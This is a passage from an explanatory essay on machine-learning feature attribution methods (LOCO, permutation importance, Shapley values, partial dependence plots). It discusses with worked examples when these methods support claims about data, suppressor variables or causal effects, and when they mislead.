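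1. Train a second model to predict the predictor from all the others.
2. Subtract its predictions from the real values, which leaves the part that the others can't explain.
3. Shuffle these leftovers among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the result and record how much the error rises.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) shows that with squared error and an ideal model, this rise is exactly twice the LOCO score, even when predictors are correlated. Both therefore measure the same thing, and the choice between them is mostly practical. LOCO requires training a new model of the outcome for each predictor, while conditional permutation requires a model of the predictor.

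LOCO can also mislead when the models are too simple. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x2 is the square of x1, and the outcome equals x2. Because x1 alone determines the outcome, x2 adds no information. But a linear model can't square x1, so without x2 it can do no better than always predicting the average, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.09. With x2, its error is zero. The positive LOCO score for x2 correctly shows that linear models need x2, but an evaluator who took it as a fact about the data would wrongly conclude that x2 adds information beyond x1.

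### An unrelated predictor that scores 2

Ordinary permutation importance can fail more badly. Ewald and colleagues consider an outcome unrelated to x1, where both the outcome and x1 are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second feature, x2, is an exact copy of x1, and the model is x1 − x2. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1.

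If we shuffle x1, the two predictors no longer cancel. The error is the outcome minus the shuffled x1 plus x2. These three quantities are independent and each has variance 1, so the squared error is 3. The permutation importance of x1 is 2, although x1 carries no information about the outcome, alone or with x2. Shuffling creates cases where x1 and x2 differ, which never happens in the data. Conditional permutation avoids this by shuffling x1 only among cases with the same x2. Because x2 determines x1, this shuffling changes nothing and the score is zero.

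Training can produce a model close to that one. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which x1 and x2 were near-copies of each other and had no connection to the outcome. Their linear model explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, yet it contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. Shuffling x1 in this term alone adds about 0.26 to a squared error of about 0.01. So even when a model is accurate, a feature with a high attribution may have no association with the outcome.

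The simulation also had three predictors associated with the outcome. The outcome was x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus a little noise, and x4 was a slightly noisy copy of x3. Permutation importance identified x4 and x5 but missed x3, probably because the models relied on x4. Models with a single predictor correctly identified all three as associated with the outcome on their own. LOCO and conditional permutation importance identified only x5, which Ewald and colleagues count as the right answer when the question is whether a predictor is associated with the outcome given the others. Strictly, x4 should count too, because it carries a little information that x3 lacks, but removing it raises the squared error by only about 0.02, compared with about 2 for x5, so its correct score is too small to notice.

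### Why LOCO identifies its target and a Shapley value does not

Raskutti and colleagues group their senses of "irrelevant" into four families: functional (about the model's formula), statistical (about a feature's association, alone or given the other features), predictive (about the accuracy of the best possible model) and causal (about interventions). In the x1 − x2 example, x1 is relevant only in the functional sense.

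They also distinguish between targeting one of these senses and identifying it. A measure identifies a sense of irrelevance if its score is zero exactly when the predictor is irrelevant in that sense. LOCO identifies predictive irrelevance almost by definition, because its ideal value is the best error without the predictor minus the best error with it. An ordinary Shapley value computed from accuracy also targets predictive irrelevance but does not identify it.

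Their counterexample is a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the outcome. x1 has variance 1, and each later step adds independent noise with variance 1. Accuracy is the amount of the outcome's variance that a set of predictors explains.

| Predictor | Variance explained alone | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| x3 | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |

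x1 adds nothing once x3 is known, so its LOCO score is zero. But the Shapley formula averages over every order in which the predictors could be added. x1 comes first in a third of those orders, where it explains 1, and adds nothing in the rest, so its Shapley score is 0.33. This score is still evidence that x1 is associated with the outcome given some group of the other predictors (here, the empty group), but not that a model with x2 and x3 needs x1.

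One fix is MinShap, a variant that takes the smallest contribution instead of the average. It correctly gives x1 and x2 zero in the chain, but it also gives both coins zero in the XOR example, because each coin contributes nothing when it is added first.

Raskutti and colleagues found that these distinctions matter for real data. They trained a random forest to distinguish two types of tumour in 461 samples, using 300 molecular measurements, and applied twelve importance methods. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the forest's predicted probability changes sharply with it. The knockoff method, which compares each predictor with a synthetic copy that has the same correlations but no link to the outcome, did not detect any information in beta-catenin beyond what the other measurements provided. MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of zero, probably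 because they share so much information. A laboratory using these scores to choose a molecule for its next experiment would choose differently depending on the method.

### What the bicycle rankings license

Permutation importance and LOCO put the bicycle predictors in different orders, but neither ranking has to be wrong, because they answer different questions.

The permutation ranking describes this forest but supports few conclusions about bicycle rentals, because temperature, season and month overlap heavily and so don't meet the condition in the table. Ewald and colleagues warn that the top-ranked predictors may get their scores from information they share with other predictors, or may not be associated with rentals at all. Plotting rentals against temperature is the easiest way to rule out the second possibility for temperature. When association is the only question, Ewald and colleagues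 suggest direct statistical tests, which seems sensible because the question involves only two variables and doesn't need a forest.

The LOCO ranking supports Ewald and colleagues' conclusion that several predictors, including temperature and season, each carry information about rentals that the other eleven predictors don't. This assumes that the forests with and without each predictor are close to the best possible, and that the scores are above zero by more than chance. But a low LOCO score doesn't show that a predictor has little to do with rentals. The month could be strongly associated with rentals and still score near zero because the forest already has the season and the date.

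### Tests and intervals

Evaluators can use ordinary statistics to test whether a score is above zero by more than chance. The first precaution is to compute importance on data that the model hasn't seen, because a model can memorise random noise in its training data and then appear to depend on it.

An interval also has to reflect the right source of uncertainty. Ewald and colleagues describe an early approach to LOCO that splits the data in half, trains on one half, and uses a standard test to compare the errors on the other. Its conclusions apply only to the models from that training set. Williamson and colleagues instead use cross-validation, which repeats the training on different parts of the data, and report the score plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. Their intervals describe the learning algorithm at a given sample size. Ordinary intervals can be wrong when a predictor's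 true importance is exactly zero. Williamson and colleagues deal with this by using separate parts of the data for estimation and testing, which leaves less data for each.

Ordinary permutation importance can wrongly identify irrelevant predictors as important when predictors are correlated, and Chamma and colleagues prove for linear models that more test data doesn't fix this. Training gives an irrelevant predictor a small weight that makes up for errors in the weights of correlated predictors, and shuffling the predictor removes this compensation. With a fixed training set, a larger test set only measures the resulting increase in error more precisely, which makes the wrong result more statistically significant. In simulations with 300 cases and 100 predictors, ordinary permutation flagged too many irrelevant predictors as the correlations grew, while conditional permutation kept its false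 positive rate at the 5% target. Both methods ranked the predictors about equally well, so ordinary permutation's problem is deciding which predictors matter at all.

They also predicted people's ages from brain scans and social variables for 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Of the 66 brain measurements that ordinary permutation found significant, 16 were not significant under conditional permutation. Nobody knows the correct list for these data, but the simulations make the shorter one more believable.

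If you test 100 irrelevant predictors at a 5% threshold, about five will pass by chance. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Knockoffs were designed for this, and *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) builds on the framework of Williamson and colleagues to do the same.

A valid test of conditional importance can still miss an association that a scientist is looking for. If two predictors are nearly identical, each adds almost no information beyond the other, and both get a score near zero. Chamma and colleagues point out that this follows from the definition of conditional importance, so a better algorithm won't fix it. One solution is to test the predictors as a group.

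Du and colleagues offer another method, which converts the predictors into independent components, scores those, and distributes the scores back to the original predictors. Suppose the outcome is 2·x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The outcome's variance is 4. The LOCO scores are 1.44 for x1 and 0 for x2, so LOCO assigns most of the variance to neither predictor. For linear models with normally distributed predictors, Du and colleagues' method matches an older formula for dividing up explained variance, which gives 2.72 to x1 and 1.28 to x2. These scores indicate which measurements carry information about the outcome, but they would be a poor guide to which measurements to pay for.

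### Suppressor variables

The main criticism of this view is that a predictor can get a high attribution score just by cancelling noise in another predictor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. The outcome is a signal s. One predictor, x1 = s + d, measures the signal plus a disturbance d, and the other, x2, is the disturbance alone. The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers s perfectly even though x2 has no association with s. Statisticians call a predictor like x2 a suppressor variable.

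If s and d are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and we use squared error, the scores are:

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of accuracy | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most popular methods share this problem, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. They propose testing whether a method has the statistical association property, meaning that it gives non-zero scores only to features that are associated with the outcome on their own. They think a method must pass this test before people can use the method to check models, make discoveries or choose what to intervene on.

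They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may see age's high attribution score and wrongly reject the model. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) describes a photograph in which a watermark overlaps the object. The best model might use the watermark only to subtract it from the picture.

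The mistake could cause harm in a fairness audit. Suppose x2 in the example above is a protected characteristic. x2 gets a high attribution score in the model x1 − x2, but the model's output equals s, which is independent of x2. If an auditor orders the developer to delete x2, the order would create the dependence it was supposed to remove, because the best remaining model is x1/2, whose output has a correlation of about 0.7 with x2.

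Defenders of importance measures can reply that the scores correctly describe each predictor's association with the outcome given the other predictors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), who derive formulas for these scores in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, agree that a suppressor does depend on the outcome once the other predictor is known. An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how useful a suppressor can be. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and her reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Before the test, her probability of diabetes is 15%. If her reading is 135 and she ate 60 grams of carbohydrate, the probability rises to about 66%. If she ate 100 grams and had the same reading, it falls to about 0.3%.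 Her breakfast is unrelated to whether she has diabetes, but a doctor would want to know what she ate before interpreting the reading.

The statistical association property also rules out too much. In the XOR example, the two coins together determine the outcome, but neither coin alone is associated with it, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at predictors one at a time misses such combinations. This seems to me a decisive objection to using the property as a general requirement for scientific discovery, though it is reasonable for anyone who only wants to know about association.

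Haufe and colleagues recommend methods that do have the property under stated conditions. The simplest, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each predictor and the model's output. In the example above, that gives 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. An evaluator can get much the same protection by reporting each predictor's LOCO score alongside the accuracy of a model that uses only that predictor. A predictor with a high LOCO score but no accuracy on its own may be a suppressor.

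It can only be a warning, because the XOR coins produce the same pattern. The XOR data could also have come from a suppressor. Suppose the outcome and x2 are independent fair coins, and x1 is 1 when they differ. Then x2 only disturbs x1, whereas in the original example it helped determine the outcome. The table of data is the same in both cases, as it was when x1 and x2 were symptoms of the outcome, so every score computed from the data and the model alone is also the same. Martin and Haufe's own version of the Shapley value does separate the two cases, but only because the analyst has to specify which variables cause which.

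## The view that attributions support causal claims under stated assumptions

Like Martin and Haufe, other researchers ask the analyst for causal knowledge, but they do so for more familiar attributions. Someone who knows the subject supplies causal assumptions, and a model makes accurate predictions. Together, the assumptions and predictions support a causal claim that neither could support alone.

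### A formula that two fields share

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) starts from the observation that Friedman's formula for the partial dependence plot is the same as the back-door adjustment formula. Judea Pearl published the back-door formula in 1993 for working out causal effects without an experiment.

Pearl writes do(X = z) for an intervention that sets X to z, whatever its value would otherwise have been. The average outcome after this intervention can differ from the average among cases where X happens to equal z. In Zhao and Hastie's example, studying longer raises a student's grade. A teacher can use the grade to estimate how long the student studied, but raising the grade won't change how long the student studied.

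To derive the formula, let W stand for all the model's predictors other than X.

1. Sort the population into groups that share the same values of W. The average outcome after the intervention is the average across groups, weighted by their size:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=z)] = \sum_w \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=z), W=w]\;P(W=w\mid do(X=z))$$

2. Suppose that X has no effect on anything in W. Then setting X moves nobody from one group to another, and the weights are just P(W = w).
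3. Suppose that within each group, the cases where X already equals z are no different from the rest in anything else that affects the outcome. Then their average outcome, E[Y | X = z, W = w], is what the whole group would get if someone set X to z.
4. Suppose that the model predicts this average correctly, so that f(z, w) = E[Y | X = z, W = w]. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=z)] = \sum_w f(z,w)\,P(W=w) = \mathbb{E}[f(z,W)] = \mathrm{PD}(z)$$

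Steps 2 and 3 hold if W meets Pearl's back-door condition, which requires that W block every back-door path and contain nothing that X affects. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, a back-door path is any route between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into X. In the bicycle example, one such path runs from temperature back to the season, on to tourists and then to rentals. Including the season or the number of tourists in W blocks it.

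Adding predictors doesn't always help. In one of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams, x4 influences both x1 and the outcome, so W should include it. But x3 influences both x4 and x1, and x5 influences both x4 and the outcome. Even if x3 and x5 are independent overall, they become related among cases with the same x4, just as the values of two dice become related once you know their sum. Including x4 therefore closes one back-door path but opens another, which stays open until W also includes x3 or x5.

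Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw the causal diagram and check the back-door condition, and suitable plots, such as partial dependence plots. Drawing the diagram is the hard part because it can't be inferred from the data.

They try this on the Boston house values, asking how air pollution affects prices in 506 areas. They assume that pollution doesn't affect any of the other predictors, such as crime and the age of the houses, which they say is their own subjective judgement. The plots for three models are mostly flat until nitric oxides reach about 0.67 parts per ten million, where prices drop. They also draw a separate curve for each area, known as an individual conditional expectation plot, and nearly all the curves drop at the same point. Even so, they conclude only that pollution might have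 this effect, or might be a proxy for another variable that does.

### A mediator and a hidden confounder

It is easy to build cases in which the model is perfect and the causal reading is wrong. Suppose that X affects the outcome both directly and through a mediator M:

M = 2X + noise, Y = X + M + noise

The best model is f = x + m, and its partial dependence plot for X has a slope of 1 because the calculation changes X while holding M fixed. In the world, raising X by 1 raises M by 2 and the outcome by 3. Step 2 of the derivation fails because changing X moves cases into different groups. If the developer drops M, the best model is 3x and the plot has the correct slope of 3.

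The slope of 1 still correctly measures a narrower effect, which is how much the outcome would change if someone raised X by 1 and held M fixed. Zhao and Hastie call this the controlled direct effect. In the Boston data, house values rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but the curves from their random forest fall with distance. Their explanation is that people will pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but other things aren't equal. For example, central districts may have more crime.

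Reading the slope as a direct effect also requires assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both M and Y. Suppose the noise in both equations is the same hidden variable U, so that M = 2X + U and Y = X + M + U. Then U always equals M − 2X, the best model is 2m − x, and the plot for X has a slope of −1, even though the direct effect is still 1 and the total effect is still 3.

Dassen shows in *PDP and Causal Interpretation* that the mediator mistake occurs in practice with random forests. Dassen simulated data from five known causal structures and compared each forest's plots with the true effect of resetting X. When X affected the outcome both directly and through another predictor (a mediator), the plots understated the effect. Larger samples made this worse, probably because a forest with more data can better separate X from the mediator, which brings the plot closer to the direct effect.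 When the other predictor was a confounder, the plots were close to the true effect, except at extreme values of X.

An unmeasured confounder is more dangerous. Suppose that X = U + noise and Y = U, where U and the noise are independent with variance 1 each, and the model has only X. Half of the variance in X comes from U, so the best prediction is x/2 and the plot has a slope of 0.5. But changing X does not change U, so the true effect of X on Y is 0. Step 3 fails because cases with a high X also tend to have a high U. If the model also had U, the best model would be f = u, and the plot for X would correctly be flat.

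An evaluator cannot detect this from the data alone. If U and the noise are normally distributed, the same data could come from a process in which Y is X/2 plus independent noise with variance 0.5, and there the true effect is 0.5. Telling the two processes apart requires knowing how X and Y came about.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, try to reduce how much that person has to know. They consider the average change in a model's prediction when an analyst switches one predictor from 0 to 1 and leaves the others alone. They argue that this change is nonzero exactly when the predictor is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

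- the model gives the true probabilities
- no relevant variable is missing
- no predictor is an effect of the outcome
- the data contain no coincidences like the XOR coins, where a cause has no association with the outcome on its own.

The analyst then doesn't need to know how the predictors affect one another. For instance, a biologist may be sure that genes affect a protein without knowing which genes affect which other genes.

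With hidden variables the result is much weaker. One source of false positives is the suppressor variable from the last section, which cancels noise in another predictor. Cheng and colleagues can remove suppressors by checking whether each predictor is associated with the outcome on its own. But they also count a proxy for a hidden cause as a correct finding, and X in the hidden confounder example is such a proxy. Their result may help an expert judge whether a model uses sensible predictors, but it doesn't show whether changing X would change the outcome.

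### Assigning the predictor at random

Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, random assignment removes the need to know about confounders. Yˣ denotes the outcome a case would have if someone set X to x.

- **Randomisation:** Yˣ is independent of the value of X that the case actually gets.
- **Consistency:** a case that gets the value x has the outcome Yˣ.
- **Positivity:** every value under consideration has some chance of being assigned.

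Then for every value x:

$$P(Y\mid X=x) = P(Y^{x}\mid X=x) = P(Y^{x}) = P(Y\mid do(X=x))$$

The first equality uses consistency, the second uses randomisation, and the third is the definition of the intervention. So X has an effect on the outcome exactly when the outcome's distribution differs across values of X. In the hidden confounder example, random assignment removes the link between U and X, so the slope falls from 0.5 to its true value of 0.

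Even without an experiment, a predictor sometimes varies as if it had been randomly assigned. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. The state of each customer's regional economy varied independently of everything else in the simulation, and its SHAP values tracked its true effect well.

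However, the lemma covers only whether X is associated with the outcome on its own, not scores that take the other predictors into account. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. Once M is known, X doesn't help predict Y, although changing X would change Y. Suppose a trial randomly assigns a drug that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. If the model includes blood pressure measured after treatment, the drug has a LOCO score of zero, and its partial dependence plot is flat in a model that uses only blood pressure. Randomisation can't prevent this, because the model includes a predictor measured after the drug was given. An evaluator who sees a treatment with no importance should check whether any of the other predictors were measured after it.

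### Shapley values that follow the causes

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build the causal assumptions into the attribution itself. They keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to the average prediction after an intervention on the known predictors:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

Janzing and colleagues also start from interventions, but they intervene on one of the program's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, so changing one can change others.

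Take the earlier model f = 2·x1, which ignores x2, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two predictors and a case where both are 1. Marginal SHAP gave scores of 2 and 0, and conditional SHAP gave 1.2 and 0.8. The causal scores depend on why the predictors are correlated:

| Why x1 and x2 are correlated | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 2 | 0 |
| a hidden variable causes both | 2 | 0 |
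| x2 causes x1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| each influences the other | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also raises x1, so x2 gets some credit. All of that credit is for an indirect effect, which the method can report separately from direct effects. If a hidden variable causes both x1 and x2, setting x2 does not change x1, so x2 gets no credit.

The user has to supply a rough causal order of the predictors, in which some can be tied. For each tied group, she also has to say whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The software estimates the rest from the training data.

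For the bicycle rentals, Heskes and colleagues assumed a causal order of long-term trend, then season, then weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals on both days. Marginal SHAP explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. The causal version also attributed part of the predictions to the season, so its explanations differed, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

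The scores in the table average over both orders of adding the predictors. Frye and co-authors instead add causes before their effects. If x2 causes x1, this gives Rozenfeld's split, with 1.6 for x2 and 0.4 for x1. Heskes and colleagues think this method may suit predictors with a clear order in time, but it is sensitive to the order the analyst declares. For a model of the XOR coins, averaging over both orders gives each coin a score of 1/4 when the prediction is 1. If the analyst declares that the first coin comes before the second, even though it has no effect on the second, the scores change to 0 and 1/2, respectively.

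Averaging also has a problem, as Raskutti and colleagues point out. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a causal Shapley value of zero doesn't show that a predictor has no effect. Suppose M = 2X + noise, the model is f = m − x, and a case has x = 1 and m = 2, while both predictors average 0. Adding X first raises the prediction by 1, because it also raises M by 2, but adding X after M lowers the prediction by 1. The score for X is therefore 0, although raising X by 1 raises the average prediction by 1. Raskutti and colleagues don't know of evidence that this happens often.

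### Plots that let the other predictors move

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, make a similar change to the partial dependence plot. They use a causal model of the predictors, which consists of an equation for each predictor in terms of its causes plus noise. To draw the curve for X:

1. Set X to a value z for every case.
2. Use the causal model to recompute every predictor that X affects, keeping each case's own noise.
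3. Run the predictive model on the results and average its predictions.
4. Repeat for other values of z.

In the mediator example, setting X to z changes M to 2z plus that case's noise, so the model f = x + m gives a curve with a slope of 3. Without step 2, the procedure produces an ordinary partial dependence plot, which has a slope of 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that a partial dependence plot shows the direct effect of a predictor on the model's output, whatever the causal diagram. This result doesn't guarantee anything about the actual outcome.

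The user needs the equations for the predictors that X affects, which is more than the rough order that causal Shapley values require. But she doesn't need to know the causes of the remaining predictors, or how any of them affect the outcome. The plots can also show the effect of a variable that the model doesn't use, such as the loan applicant's job in the earlier example. A causal model of how losing the job would affect the applicant's income is enough to show how the lender's prediction would change.

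The choice of plot can reverse a conclusion. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others, and used a published diagram of how the proteins affect each other. The partial dependence plot, the accumulated local effects plot and SHAP all showed the prediction falling as the protein PKA increased. The prediction rose when the proteins that PKA affects were allowed to change in response.

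All of this depends on the diagram, and Loftus and colleagues show in a simulation that a wrong one produces misleading curves even when the predictive model is good. One response is to learn the diagram from data, as *Causal SHAP* (2025) does for Shapley values. It uses the PC algorithm, which finds which variables are directly linked and then the direction of as many links as it can. Often the data can't determine every direction. When Loftus and colleagues ran the same algorithm on measurements of breast tumours, it couldn't determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse, and the curve for cell shape depended on the answer. They recommend drawing the curves for all the plausible diagrams, which at least shows the uncertainty.

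Neither method corrects for a hidden confounder. In that example the model is x/2 and there are no other predictors to recompute, so the causal dependence plot still has a slope of 0.5. This slope correctly describes the effect of x on the model's output but not on the outcome.

### Estimating the effect directly

If causal conclusions require a causal diagram anyway, evaluators could skip the attribution and use the diagram to estimate the effect directly. Dillon and colleagues' simulation is a good argument for doing so. In it, larger discounts appeared from the SHAP values to make customers less likely to renew, when discounts actually helped slightly. The sales team offered the biggest discounts to people who had little need for the product, and need was not in the data. Need was therefore an ordinary hidden confounder, and no method that relies only on the measured predictors would have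 avoided the error.

The result for advertising is more worrying because SHAP showed a positive effect on renewals when advertising had none in the simulation. The data included everything that influenced advertising, so the back-door condition held. But the learning algorithm was biased toward simple models, and the model used advertising to summarize two real causes, how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded. The model could predict well and still violate step 4, because advertising usually varied with those causes. So Zhao and Hastie's first requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, and accuracy on test data can't confirm that a model meets it.

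Dillon and colleagues then used double machine learning:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the possible confounders, leaving out anything that advertising affects.
2. Train another model to predict renewals from the same confounders.
3. Subtract both sets of predictions from the real values, and test whether the leftover variation in advertising predicts the leftover variation in renewals.

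This analysis found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The method works well because it uses machine learning only to remove the influence of the confounders, and the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors. *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (2023) shows that a related estimate of an average effect can reach the usual statistical precision even when the underlying models converge more slowly.

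But double machine learning still needs a correct diagram. If an analyst lists the mediator M as a confounder in the first example, the method returns 1 instead of 3, and in the example where U is hidden, it returns 0.5 instead of 0. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes a common check, which is to add a random extra cause and see whether the estimate changes. A correct estimate shouldn't change, but the wrong estimate in the hidden confounder example wouldn't change either, so the check would miss the error. Unlike plots, direct estimation has ways to handle hidden confounders. Chen, Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Double Machine Learning of Continuous Treatment Effects with Additive Instrumental Variables*, estimate a whole curve of effects by using a variable that shifts the predictor but is unrelated to the hidden confounders and affects the outcome only through the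 predictor.

Defenders of plots can reply that an average effect hides the shape of the relationship. A single slope for pollution would miss the sudden drop at 0.67. This argument is weaker now that direct methods can estimate curves too. *Double Debiased Machine Learning Nonparametric Inference with Continuous Treatments* (2020) estimates the average outcome at each level of a treatment, such as hours of job training, along with its uncertainty. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) applies the same kind of correction to a partial dependence curve. An uncorrected plot can also get the shape wrong. When Zhao and Hastie plotted fuel economy against acceleration for 398 car models, the curves from their three algorithms went in different directions.

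The better defense of plots is that they suggest hypotheses. An analyst with a trained model can plot dozens of predictors in an afternoon, while each direct estimate needs its own list of confounders and a justification for that list. Zhao and Hastie defend plots on these grounds, but say that plots shouldn't replace an experiment or a careful observational study.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) is stricter, and tells clinical researchers not to use partial dependence plots for causal questions. This is too strict as a general rule, because a plot of a randomised treatment can show its effect if the model is good and its other predictors were all measured before treatment. The advice is still sensible for most readers, since published studies often describe attributions in causal terms without giving a diagram. The objection therefore seems right about the size of an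 effect. Anyone who needs to know that size for a decision should estimate it directly, and an evaluator who receives only a plot should treat the effect as a conjecture.

A plot can help estimate a causal effect, as in Zhao and Hastie's analysis of 39,797 news articles. Articles with emotional headlines got up to 30% more shares, but after averaging over the other predictors the difference was at most 10%. They assumed that editors choose the headline near the end, so that it doesn't affect the other predictors, and that the data included every confounder. A publisher who doubts either assumption could test the effect by assigning headlines at random and counting the shares.

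## The view that attributions are too unreliable to serve as evidence

The three views so far disagree about how far a score is evidence about anything beyond the model, but they all treat it as good evidence about the model itself. Sceptics doubt that it is good evidence even about the model. They point to theorems and small examples in which a correctly computed score, read in the obvious way, leads to a false conclusion about the model. Some of them want people who make important decisions to use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

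The problem appears even in a model with one predictor. Suppose f(x) = x² − x and the baseline cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average prediction is 1/3, because x² averages 1/3 and x averages 0. At x = 1 the prediction is 0, so SHAP gives x a score of −1/3. Someone who takes the minus sign to mean that x is holding the output down might lower x to raise the output. But lowering x to 0.9 reduces the output to −0.09, and the output rises to 0.11 if x is raised to 1.1.

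The arithmetic is correct, since the prediction is 1/3 below average. But the model g(x) = (1 − x)/3 also predicts 0 at x = 1 and averages 1/3, so its score is −1/3 too, and its output falls as x rises. Someone who knows only the prediction and the score can't tell which of the two models produced them.

Many medical risks are high at both ends of a scale and low in the middle. A patient whose blood pressure is slightly above the safest level may still have a below-average risk, and so a negative score for blood pressure, even though a further rise would increase her risk.

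### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that the same thing can happen with any attribution method that has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores, and a part of the model that uses only one predictor gives its credit to that predictor.

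SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

Suppose an evaluator has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near a case, such as whether a small increase in income would raise an applicant's score, and a rule for turning attributions into an answer. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it gives a yes when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it gives a no when the correct answer is no. Since she doesn't know which model she is facing, each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

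The theorem needs one assumption about the models and one about the baseline. The models must be flexible enough that one could add to any of them a bent line in one predictor that stays flat near the case. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must include some cases outside the flat stretch. Then, for every rule:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that correctly identifies 90% of the models where more income helps will therefore correctly identify at most 10% of the models where it doesn't. Someone who ignored the attributions and answered yes at random 90% of the time would do just as well.

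The proof constructs two models that have the same scores but behave in opposite ways near the case. The example below uses the same baseline and case, x = 1.

1. Start with the models x and −x. At x = 1 the output of x rises and the output of −x falls. Their scores are 1 and −1.
2. Add to the rising model a function that is zero near the case. For instance, add −8x when x is below 0 and nothing when x is above 0. The new model returns x for positive values and −7x for negative ones.
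3. By linearity, the score changes by the score of the added function. By completeness, that is the function's value at the case minus its average over the baseline, which is 0 − 2. The new model's score is 1 − 2 = −1.
4. The new model still rises at x = 1, but it now has the same score as −x. Any rule that looks only at scores must treat the two alike. If it answers yes with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p.

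The bend can be any size, so one can give the rising model any score. With several predictors, one can add a bend for each. Because of this, more sophisticated rules don't help.

### What happened with trained networks

Trained models might be better behaved than the worst models in their class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training neural networks on tabular and image data and setting two tasks. The first was to determine which way to change a feature to move the output in a given direction, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. The second was to determine whether the network was sensitive to a feature near a given input, which matters to a developer who suspects that the network relies on a spurious feature.

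The comparison included SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and three methods that the theorem doesn't cover because they lack completeness: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can beat many of the more elaborate methods.

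The poor results on direction are unsurprising, because the sign of a SHAP value is a bad guide to direction even for a linear model. If income has a positive coefficient, everyone with a below-average income gets a negative score, although more income would raise each of their predictions. Dividing the score by the predictor's signed distance from its average recovers the coefficient, but this doesn't work for curved models. In the x² − x example, it gives −1/3, while the true slope is 1.

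### Predictors that cannot change the prediction

An evaluator may only want to know which predictors mattered most, regardless of direction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values can get this wrong too. Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that returns 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and returns 0 otherwise. In the case to explain, all four features are 0, so the prediction is 0.

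If x2, x3 and x4 stay at 0, the prediction stays at 0 whatever x1 is, and no smaller set of features guarantees this. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such minimal set, so x2, x3 and x4 are relevant and x1 is irrelevant. But when all 16 inputs are equally likely, x1 gets a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others get −0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

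This is because x1 is informative to someone who doesn't yet know the other features. When no features are known, the average output is 3/16. Learning that x1 is 0 doubles the average to 3/8, because the output is never 1 when x1 is 1. x1 contributes nothing only when it is learned last, after the other three features.

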